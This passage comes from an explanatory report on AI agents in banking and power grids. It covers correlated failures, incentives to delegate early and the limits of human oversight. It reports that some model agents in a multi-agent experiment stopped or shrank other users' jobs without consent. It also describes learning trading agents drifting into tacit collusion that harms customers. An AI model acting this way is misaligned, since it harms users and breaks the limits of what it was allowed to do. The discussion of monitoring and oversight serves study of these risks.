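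Nothing switched on Power Peg for seven years. In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if Knight deleted the old code from every server. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so Power Peg remained on it. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

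The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on the day the programme started. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of its own in response. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

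Knight's unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind under heavy trading. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

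Testing any of the seven updated servers would not have revealed the problem. The loss required a combination of old code, a moved counter, a reused flag and a missed server, and the first two had been harmless for years. An agent that changes settings on a bank's systems could create a similar combination if it doesn't know what a setting used to do. But an agent that read internal messages might have connected the 97 emails with the previous week's installation. A much simpler program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could also have helped, since it would have shown millions leaving and only 212 entering. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind.

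Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets. The error also gave some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and some better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. But the market kept working, because other firms were willing to take the opposite side of Knight's trades.

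### When many firms make the same decision

Markets can absorb one firm's mistake as long as the other firms behave differently. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, and each sale of €100 million lowers the bond's price by 0.5%. A news report that later proves false suggests that the bond's issuer is in trouble.

1. Each fund's agent reads the report and concludes that the bond has become too risky for the fund.
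2. If one fund sells €100 million, the price falls by 0.5% and other investors buy at a small discount.
3. If all ten sell, the price falls by 5%.
4. Some other investors bought the bond with borrowed money, and their lenders make them sell once the price has fallen by 3%. They sell too.
5. The agents treat the falling price as confirmation of the report and sell whatever they have left.

The false report matters little if one agent believes it. It becomes expensive when enough agents believe it to push the price past 3%.

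Agents can also do damage by withdrawing from a market. Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, and they earn the small difference between the two prices. When prices swing sharply, a market maker's agent may sensibly stop making offers until prices settle. Competitors take over the business if only one firm stops, but if they all stop, investors who need to sell find no buyers at anything near the last price, and a few trades can move the price a long way.

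Payments can stop for a similar reason, because banks rely on incoming money to fund outgoing payments. In a simple example, ten banks form a circle, each owing €100 million to the next and holding €150 million in cash. Normally they all pay at once and end the day with what they had at the start. If a rumour spreads that one of them is in difficulty, a bank's agent might reasonably decide to keep at least €100 million in hand until the bank's incoming payment arrives. If only one bank does this, the other nine still pay, so the cautious bank receives its money and then pays as well. If all ten do it, each has only €50 million to spare and waits for the bank that owes it money. A billion euros of payments is then stuck, although every bank has enough cash to pay what it owes. None of the agents can see the whole circle, but an operator that could see it could settle all ten payments together.

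The Financial Stability Board warns that if firms rely on the same models, data or infrastructure, they may behave alike and make market stress worse. A bank cannot see this risk in its own accounts, because the risk depends on what other banks have installed.

### Ten banks, independent or correlated

A small calculation shows how much it matters whether agents fail at the same time. Suppose ten banks each use an agent that has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake during a market panic. In the first column of figures, the agents fail independently. In the middle column, there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes all ten fail, and separate errors bring each agent's total risk to 10%. In the last column, the agents share one blind spot and always fail together.

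| | Independent failures | Half of each agent's risk is shared | All of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no bank fails | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that at least five fail | 0.16% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

If the financial system can cope with four failures but not five, agents that fail independently would overwhelm it in about one panic in 600. If half the risk were shared, the agents would overwhelm it in one panic in 20. A supervisor who tested each bank separately would measure the same 10% failure rate in every case.

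Experience could also mislead the supervisor. With independent agents, about two panics in three would bring at least one failure, so people would soon learn that the agents were fallible. With fully shared risk, nine panics in ten would pass without any failure, so the more dangerous system would look safer until all ten banks failed together.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in an event known as the flash crash. The programs involved were conventional trading algorithms. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated together and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

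The regulators traced the crash to one large investor who wanted protection against a fall in share prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule made sense only if high volume meant plenty of buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast trading firms then pass the contracts back and forth and push the volume up to 60,000 a minute, it sells 5,400, even though no new investors have arrived who want to keep them.

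Something close to this happened in the flash crash, according to the official account quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., selling by the original investor, high-frequency traders and others drove the futures down by about 3%. Firms that profit from gaps between related prices bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Then, in about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but absorbed almost none of the selling because they bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

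Many firms then pulled out. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the official report describes how selling pressure led important participants to withdraw and liquidity to disappear. With so few orders left, some securities traded at absurd prices.

The firms involved ran several different programs. One algorithm sold, others traded quickly for a small profit, and others kept related prices in line. Each responded to prices and volumes that the others had helped to create. If banks bought their agents from different suppliers, the agents would share fewer weaknesses, but one agent's actions could still trigger another's in the same way.

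The crash is also an argument for using agents. The selling algorithm could not check why the price was falling, whereas a person, or an agent with some discretion, could have slowed down. Whether an agent would do so depends on its instructions, and one told to finish the sale within 20 minutes might treat the falling price as a reason to sell faster.

### What happens when agents share a resource

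*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of agents' individual choices from the effect of making the same choices together. In each group, nine agents read the same record and chose where to send a request, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers then added a number to the agents' instructions, using the same number for all nine agents in some groups and a different number for each agent in others.

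The researchers used the same 24 numbers in both arrangements and showed each number to nine agents, so the full set of instructions was identical and only the grouping changed. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the agents shared a number and 7.25 when their numbers differed. With Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25.

Overall, the agents' choices barely changed. Sol's agents chose the option labelled A in 160 of 216 requests with shared numbers and in 158 with different ones. Yet nine of the 24 Sol groups completed all eight jobs when the numbers differed, and none did when they were shared. As with the ten banks, studying only the average agent would not have revealed the difference.

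This result is partly reassuring because it suggests that banks could use the same model and still act differently if their agents received different information. But Haiku chose A whatever number it received. And in a panic, a signal that all banks share, such as a collapsing price, may outweigh any differences between them.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on agents that work for different people. They built 77 scenarios in which users competed for something scarce. The users were researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers sharing an order or a booking. In each scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served everybody with a team of agents, one for each user. They used up to five models and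 normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

The table gives results for two of the models when the separate agents could send each other messages. For the budget and the queue, the figures show how much value the agents achieved compared with the best possible plan. For the clinic, they show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

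| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Opus 5, one agent for all | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The computing budget most resembles a payment system, because each agent's spending leaves less for the others. When four Sonnet 5 agents shared the budget, 66% of them acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. If banks' agents all waited for others to act, they would produce the frozen circle of payments described above, though the tested agents had no money at stake and faced no rumours.

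Other agents went too far in the opposite direction. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group, so judging agents by total results can hide harm to individual users, such as a bank whose payment another agent has pushed aside.

Letting the agents message each other did not always help. Without messages, teams managing the computing budget achieved only 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%) in the runs that allowed a comparison, though they could still read shared patient notes. Some urgent patients whose details had arrived in pieces didn't get an appointment in time. In 80% of those cases, at least one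 agent had all the facts by the end.

Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents clear rules: insist on a same-day appointment, use information from any caller and book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than that of a single agent serving everyone without those rules. In the computing budget experiment, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. Competing banks are unlikely to let one agent direct all of theirs, but a payment system's operator can set rules on which payments go first. The experiments suggest that such rules may matter more than the quality of any one bank's agent.

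### Collusion without an agreement

Agents that behave alike can also harm customers when markets are calm. Suppose two market makers use agents that learn by trial and error. Whenever one agent offers customers a better price, the other matches it, and both earn less. After enough attempts, both may settle on worse prices for customers, even though they have never communicated and nobody at either firm has told them to cooperate. The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji have studied this kind of collusion among simulated traders that learn.

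Two agents that have learned not to disturb each other may produce calm prices at their customers' expense. This is easy to overlook because both firms' results look excellent, and it complicates the case for stability. However, trading programs that learn from profits differ from language models that follow written instructions, so a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Will agents make panics worse?

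Economists disagree about whether AI will speed up financial crises. Jon Danielsson and others expect it to, but some experiments suggest otherwise. Federal Reserve staff have studied herding by language models, and in such tests the models have sometimes herded less than people do.

Both could be right, because herding in these experiments means only ignoring private information and copying the crowd. For example, a person might have good reason to think a share is cheap but sell it because everyone else is selling. An agent that sticks to its own information avoids this mistake. But if ten agents read the same news with the same model, their information is nearly identical, so all ten can sell at once without copying each other.

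So where agents get their information matters more than how willing they are to follow a crowd. Agents that know different things, such as their own customers' plans, should often disagree, and some will buy when others sell. Such disagreement is less likely when they all depend on the same news feed and market prices. The experiment with shared and different numbers supports this, although it involved no trading.

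How quickly an agent sells can also depend on what it gains by selling first. If a bond is slightly overpriced, an agent loses little by waiting for better information. But if the last investor to leave a failing fund gets nothing, even an agent that doubts a rumour about the fund has a reason to sell immediately, because other investors may believe it. Better reasoning doesn't remove this incentive and may help the agent recognise it sooner.

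Agents' speed can limit a fall in prices or make it worse. Fast agents can spot a price that has fallen too far and buy before the fall spreads, but only if they have spare cash and permission to take the risk. When losses have used up both, the remaining buyers may be pension funds and other slow investors whose staff need hours to decide. Agents that sell within seconds could then push prices far down before those investors decide whether to buy.

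## Why do institutions delegate before reliability has been shown?

A bank can hand decisions to an agent too early even if its managers are careful and know about the risk. The savings appear long before a rare loss does, other people bear part of the damage, rivals that delegate may win business, and the work grows faster than the number of trained staff. These four causes need different remedies. Better measurement would help with the first, but a firm that knows exactly how much damage it does to others may still delegate because it doesn't pay for that damage.

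### Savings appear before losses

Suppose delegating to an AI agent saves a firm €10 million a year but causes a loss of €200 million once in ten years, on average. The expected loss is €20 million a year, twice the saving, but in nine years out of ten the accounts show only the saving. A manager who introduces the agent and changes jobs after three years has a 73% chance of leaving before a loss occurs.

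Regular reporting can reinforce this impression. The Financial Stability Board wants boards of directors to receive reports on failures and high-risk uses of AI, and says they may also receive figures on time saved, use by staff and customer satisfaction. Staff can fill in those figures every month, but the number of catastrophic failures will be zero both for a safe agent and for an unsafe one that has been lucky so far.

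The Financial Stability Board also expects directors to reconsider past decisions not to use AI for certain tasks. This is sensible because the technology improves, but each review is another chance to approve delegation, and a single approval can start changes that are hard to undo. Directors never review some delegation because employees adopt AI tools without permission, a practice known as shadow AI.

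### An invented example

Suppose the firm bears only €6 million of the €20 million in expected annual losses. The rest falls on its customers, other firms or, if the firm runs a grid, people who lose power. If delegation brings in €10 million a year before losses, the firm gains €10 million − €6 million = €4 million a year, while society as a whole loses €10 million (€10 million − €20 million).

Lawmakers respond by doubling the firm's liability to €12 million. Delegation now costs the firm a net €2 million a year, and it would refuse to delegate if it had no competitors. But a rival has already delegated, and refusing would cost the firm €5 million a year in lost business, so it still delegates.

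Refusing to delegate would cost the firm less than delegating only if the law held the firm liable for more than €15 million of the damage, or three quarters of the total. Without the rival, the threshold would be €10 million.

The rival faces the same choice. The table shows each firm's annual result in millions of euros, assuming that if only one firm delegates, it takes €5 million of business from the other.

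| | Rival refuses | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm refuses** | Firm 0, rival 0 | Firm −5, rival +3 |
| **Firm delegates** | Firm +3, rival −5 | Firm −2, rival −2 |

Each firm does better by delegating, whatever its rival does, so both delegate and each loses €2 million a year. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that stopped both firms from delegating would leave each €2 million a year better off, so firms in this position may have good reason to ask for regulation of their own industry.

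Liability also stops deterring delegation when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. If the firm has only €100 million, it can pay at most half of a €200 million loss. Its expected cost is then at most €10 million a year, whatever the law requires, and it will delegate if it has a rival in the market. Damage on this scale occurs in the energy sector. The Californian utility PG&E went through bankruptcy after the Camp Fire, a catastrophic wildfire in 2018. No AI agent was involved in that fire.

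The example depends on competition, which many utilities don't face. A utility that is the only supplier in its area can't lose customers to a rival, and a regulator usually decides which costs it may pass on to them. That regulator can discourage or encourage the use of AI. According to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*, PG&E wants to monitor its network around the clock, using 5.5 million meters, 600 infrared cameras, and AI forecasts from 1,600 weather stations. California regulators are resisting the spending to keep bills down. In Arizona, by contrast, a regulator has taken the initiative. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announces an investigation into using AI in the daily operation of energy and water plants to make supplies more efficient and reliable.

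### More work than trained staff can do

Zhang and colleagues argue that dispatchers' workload is growing faster than their number. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for utilities considering AI, adds that equipment is ageing and that grid operators need to make decisions faster than traditional methods allow.

Suppose a bank has ten analysts who each check 60 suspicious payments a day. Alerts then double to 1,200 a day, and a new analyst needs a year of training. The bank can halve the time spent on each case, leave half of the cases unchecked, or let an agent handle the simpler half. Using the agent can be the best option even if it does worse than an unhurried analyst would.

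A shortage of analysts is a better reason for early delegation than competition, because not delegating is also risky. The shortage should be temporary, since the bank can train more analysts, but it becomes permanent if the bank cuts training because it now has an agent.

Agents can also create a shortage of people to check their work. The Financial Stability Board notes that people cannot realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as use of agents grows. If the agent prepares all 1,200 cases and the ten analysts approve them, each analyst has four minutes per case in an eight-hour day. When the volume doubles again, each has two minutes. At some point a manager will propose that analysts check only a sample, and the agent will then act on its own in most cases. The bank will have made that change because of the workload, without new evidence that the agent is reliable.

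### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

Months without a disaster make such changes easier to defend, even though they are weak evidence of safety. Suppose the bank starts out believing there is a 50% chance that its agent is perfectly safe and a 50% chance that it is dangerous, meaning it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After one year without a disaster, the probability that the agent is dangerous falls only to 47%. After three years, it is still 42%.

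Comparing agents to employees encourages this mistake. A bank often gives a new employee more authority after a good first year, which is reasonable because banks have long experience of how people fail. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune reports that the Board removed this advice from the final version in October and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

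Some of the staff who did the work by hand then retire or move to other jobs, and the rest get out of practice. Meanwhile, the bank rebuilds its processes. The Financial Stability Board describes large international financial groups that treat AI as a strategic priority and have redesigned their workflows from end to end. Once the forms, data feeds and deadlines are designed for an agent, the bank cannot simply give the work back to people.

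Reversing delegation can therefore cost more than refusing it would have. If the firm in the example bears €12 million of the damage and has no rival, delegation costs it €2 million a year, and it would have refused had it known this at the start. If it learns this only after dismissing its staff, and rebuilding the team costs €15 million, it needs seven and a half years to recover that money. Managers who plan five years ahead would therefore keep the agent.

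Rules can become hard to change in the same way. Power engineers test equipment and set limits on its use before connecting it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if operators write rules for agents only after the agents are running, existing practice will determine those rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The design did not allow for damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but hot gas had damaged them on several earlier shuttle flights. After each safe return, engineers and managers studied the damage and accepted it as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see a departure from their original standard as normal, usually without feeling that they have broken a rule.

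This idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because organisations often relax standards that experience has shown to be too strict, and those cases attract little attention when they end well. An explanation based on culture may also understate the responsibility of the people in charge. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching because of the cold, and their managers overruled them. One way to distinguish learning from drift is to check whether the organisation decided in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a check.

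Agents could make such drift harder to notice. The shuttle's seals came back visibly damaged, and engineers had to explain why. An agent that almost pays the wrong account may leave no sign of it unless the bank records near misses, so its managers may never know there was anything to explain.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI systems take over one task after another, this dependence weakens, and people lose influence even if no single step looks dangerous. Competition discourages anyone from stopping. For example, a payments clerk at a bank can question a strange instruction or report it to a supervisor, and that check is lost when the last clerk is replaced, even if nobody meant to remove it.

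Critics of this argument ask why people would let the process continue if their AI systems do what they want, since those systems could help them notice the danger and act together. The argument also gives no measure of how fast or how far its mechanisms operate. A supervisor could interrupt these mechanisms, for example by ordering a bank to keep enough trained staff. The narrower claim that one bank can lose the ability to take back work it has delegated requires far fewer assumptions than a forecast about society.

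### Buying an agent from a supplier

A small bank that cannot build its own agent can rent one from a specialist supplier, which may do the job much better than the bank's own programmers. But the bank is then responsible for a system it did not design and can only partly examine.

The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may also replace the model behind a product without adequate notice. If a supplier switches to a cheaper model, a bank's earlier tests may no longer apply, and the bank may only notice the change when it sees an odd payment. Returning to the earlier version can be difficult or impossible.

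A bank can begin to delegate without deciding to, because new AI features can arrive in an update to software it already uses. To reduce this risk, some international banks write contracts that require suppliers to announce changes. They also read suppliers' release notes to find new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved.

Limited access to models makes them harder to test. To protect their trade secrets, many suppliers provide only a model card, which summarizes a model's data, uses and known weaknesses. According to the Financial Stability Board, these cards are generally not written for finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems. More openness would help only up to a point, because suppliers may not fully understand how their own models arrive at answers, as the supplier of an insurer's language model admits in one of the Board's examples.

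A bank that can't get enough information about an agent can run more tests, limit it to low-risk work or supervise it more closely. The Financial Stability Board calls these measures "sub-optimal" and says that a bank may decide not to use the product if the measures don't reduce the risk enough. Deciding not to use it is easier for a bank whose competitors are also holding back.

Many institutions also depend on the same few suppliers for models, cloud computing and hardware, and one company may provide several of these. A bank that buys two agents from different suppliers may therefore find that both run on the same model. The Financial Stability Board named dependence on a few suppliers as a key vulnerability in 2024 and later studied how authorities can monitor it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

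The Financial Stability Board advises institutions to plan for the loss of a supplier by arranging another one or preparing to do the work by hand. But if a widely used model fails, dozens of banks whose plans seem sound individually could turn to the same few alternatives on the same day, and a bank that has let its staff go cannot do the work by hand.

The bank remains accountable for the results, whatever the supplier does. This gives the bank a good reason to choose its supplier carefully, but gives the supplier less reason to prevent rare failures, especially if the contract limits what the supplier has to pay.

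### What developers say about safeguards

The most direct evidence of pressure comes from people who build agents. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. Their agents were most commonly for customer support, information technology and corporate services, though one handled bank transactions and another answered questions about credit cards. The interviewers asked each developer to rank five risks of their own product and explain the order. The developers then discussed one risk that their team had tried to reduce, listing its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against each.

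The table shows how many developers mentioned each obstacle to adding safeguards.

| Obstacle | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Risk seen as another team's responsibility | 15 |
| Less capable or less useful agent | 12 |
| Other business priorities | 10 |
| Lack of time | 9 |
| Higher running costs | 6 |
| Conflicting priorities between teams | 6 |

Safeguards add complexity to an already complicated system, and developers have to keep updating them as attackers find new methods. Safeguards can also remove what customers are paying for. One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. Another team had too few engineers and built other features before safeguards.

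It was often unclear who was responsible for an agent's failures. One developer promised to make the agent's results as reproducible as possible but considered any remaining problem "the organization's responsibility". Another saw the agent as a tool and thought the office worker using it was to blame if it didn't work well. A bank that buys such an agent may be relying on a developer who expects the bank to handle the remaining risk.

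Commercial pressure also favoured safety. Fourteen developers prioritised risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 12 prioritised failures after release, and 11 prioritised regulatory breaches. The developer of the credit card agent said that mistakes were "not tolerable" because they could cost users heavily. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers acted mainly on risks that threatened the product's success, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses.

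This pattern fits the first two causes of early delegation. Companies fix frequent errors because they annoy customers, but a rare failure that mostly hurts other people does not affect sales in the same way. The study included no questions specifically about rare catastrophes, and it covers a single company. All 35 developers had worked on reducing risks, so they may have been more concerned about safety than most. The study also does not count how many agents went on sale with known weaknesses.

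### What New York asked its utilities

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted standards. The commission saw a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. It named invented answers, configuration errors and cyberattacks among the dangers.

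New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Rory Christian, the commission's chair, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that any new tool brings risks. Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, called AI in critical infrastructure a threat that had not existed a few years earlier.

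The companies' replies show interest in AI but no sign of haste. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find faulty equipment early. It added that it would "continue to evaluate opportunities". National Grid said it would provide the list and pointed to its policies on protecting customers' data. Neither company mentioned letting an agent run any part of the grid.

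The order covers AI of every kind, including programs that predict power cuts. It shows that AI had spread through utilities before their regulator had a full list of its uses. This is good evidence that adoption outpaced oversight, but weaker evidence that utilities adopted AI before it was shown to be reliable, because a utility may have tested a forecasting program thoroughly without telling the regulator.

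Adoption surveys have a similar limitation. They show that about half of financial firms use or are testing agents, but not whether the firms felt pressure to do so or simply found the agents useful. The Financial Stability Board lists the wish for a stronger competitive position among the reasons institutions adopt AI, along with efficiency and better risk management, but it does not estimate how much each reason matters.

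### Evidence of restraint

Many institutions are holding back. Banks remain cautious about core financial decisions, and the Financial Stability Board suggests that their boards consider banning some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. Wilden reports that uneven results and poor records are limiting the wider use of AI at utilities.

Many AI pilots also fail. Idaho National Laboratory cites figures from several industries suggesting that 95% of organisations see little or no measurable return on AI investment, and that only 5% of pilot projects deliver lasting value. If this is right, most pilots end long before anyone depends on them. But the laboratory attributes most failures to a poor match between what the business needs and what the organisation can do, so these failures provide little evidence about safety. An agent that saves a lot of money but fails once in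 ten years would easily pass a test of business value.

Some developers have given their agents less freedom. One IBM team replaced a keyword search with an agent, which made the product more adaptable but its results less repeatable. The team's developer told Lee and colleagues that the agent now follows a "predefined workflow". Of the 35 developers, 15 had restricted their agents' adaptability, and seven had added steps at which a person must confirm or revise an action. Firms have little reason to announce that they have withdrawn an agent, so it is hard to know how often they do this.

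Liability restrains firms too, especially those without rivals. It works best when victims can show who caused the damage and when competitors face the same rules. Poor records weaken it, because a court cannot easily assign blame if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

Developers face pressure to release agents with fewer safeguards, and AI has spread through utilities faster than regulators have tracked it. But there is little direct evidence so far that banks or grid operators are giving agents final authority over their most dangerous decisions. Pressure to delegate may be more likely to show in less visible ways, such as shorter reviews and approvals that cover only a sample.

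### The cost of waiting

Refusing to use AI also carries risks. The Financial Stability Board notes that an institution without it may be worse at detecting fraud. Criminals use AI too, and it can greatly shorten the time between the discovery of a security flaw and the first attack on it. A bank that relies only on slow manual checks could fall further behind every year.

Suppose a bank and its customers lose €30 million a year to fraud, and an agent would reduce this by a fifth, or €6 million. Waiting three years for better evidence would mean €18 million of avoidable fraud. If the agent's rare failures cost €2 million a year on average, waiting loses €4 million a year, but if they cost €20 million, waiting saves €14 million a year. The right choice depends on the average cost of rare failures, which a short pilot cannot measure.

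The bank could instead let the agent draft fraud rules for analysts to approve, as one large bank already does. If that prevents €5 million of fraud a year, giving the agent full authority would prevent only €1 million more. A utility could likewise use AI to spot wildfires on camera without letting it switch off power lines. In such cases, an institution loses much less by withholding final authority than by doing without AI.

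## What can stop an agent's error before it does serious damage?

A bank that leaves final decisions to its staff relies on them to notice the agent's errors before a payment goes out, and to still know the work well enough to take over. Experiments and decades of experience with automated plants suggest that people do this badly when the machine is usually right. Institutions can also use other AI systems to monitor the agent, and programs that automatically block certain actions, but these miss some errors too.

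### Wrong advice misleads experts too

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

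These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, but a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals did make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in that study, correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice lowered people's accuracy below what they achieved on their own. The same review cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to verify. Explanations did not reliably reduce this bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers. An agent can attach a fluent explanation to every proposal, so a bank shouldn't count on explanations to keep its reviewers alert.

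People can also rely too little on a machine. A study by Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI system that is usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give these people useful help.

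None of this evidence comes from a treasury or a control room. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias affects experts, but they are not good evidence of how large the effect would be among dispatchers or payments staff.

### Why rare errors get past a reviewer

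A payment agent worth using would be wrong far less often than the simulated mammogram product, and rarer errors are harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did.

Suppose an analyst checks 120 proposed payments a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. The analyst will see a dangerous one about every 83 working days. If the analyst recognises 70% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly objects to 1% of the good ones, 10,000 proposals will lead to about 100 mistaken objections and, on average, 0.7 correct ones. Each mistaken objection delays a payment and takes up a colleague's time, so the analyst learns to object less.

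Catching 70% of dangerous errors is valuable, but it makes them only about three times rarer. The bank in the earlier example needed its billion-euro losses to become eleven times rarer to break even.

The Financial Stability Board suggests in its June draft that institutions reward careful review and investigate staff who approve everything without changes. But if only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, a careful reviewer also approves almost everything, so institutions can't use the approval record to tell that person from someone who never reads the proposals.

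*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, including its timing and the ways it can fail. A bank could test its reviewers by planting bad proposals among the agent's real ones and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of ordinary bags. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find. However, they may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes, in which case the test would overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

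### Loss of skill and lack of time

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that designers of automated plants automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the supervising operator, who keeps the hardest work but loses the routine work that provided practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level by hand with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and may set the process swinging. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, and handling it takes more skill than normal, but lack of practice has left them with less.

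Skill also depends on knowing the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. A treasurer whose agent stops at 4 p.m. would need to work out which payments had gone out, which were waiting and what commitments the agent had made to other banks. The agent could help by keeping a clear summary of this, unless the fault that stopped it also corrupted the summary.

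Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the system can no longer do so. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail in ways that are obvious to operators.

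The first supervisors of a new system learned the work by doing it, and Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants relied on skills that later generations would not have. DIGIT reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance in October lists loss of skill among the risks of AI. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems get the least practice at work, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

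Agents can also act too fast for people to check every step. If an agent takes 300 steps in two minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 100 minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every action in a long task "impossible by construction". People can approve only some of the steps, and someone has to choose which ones before knowing where the agent will go wrong.

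### Using AI to watch AI

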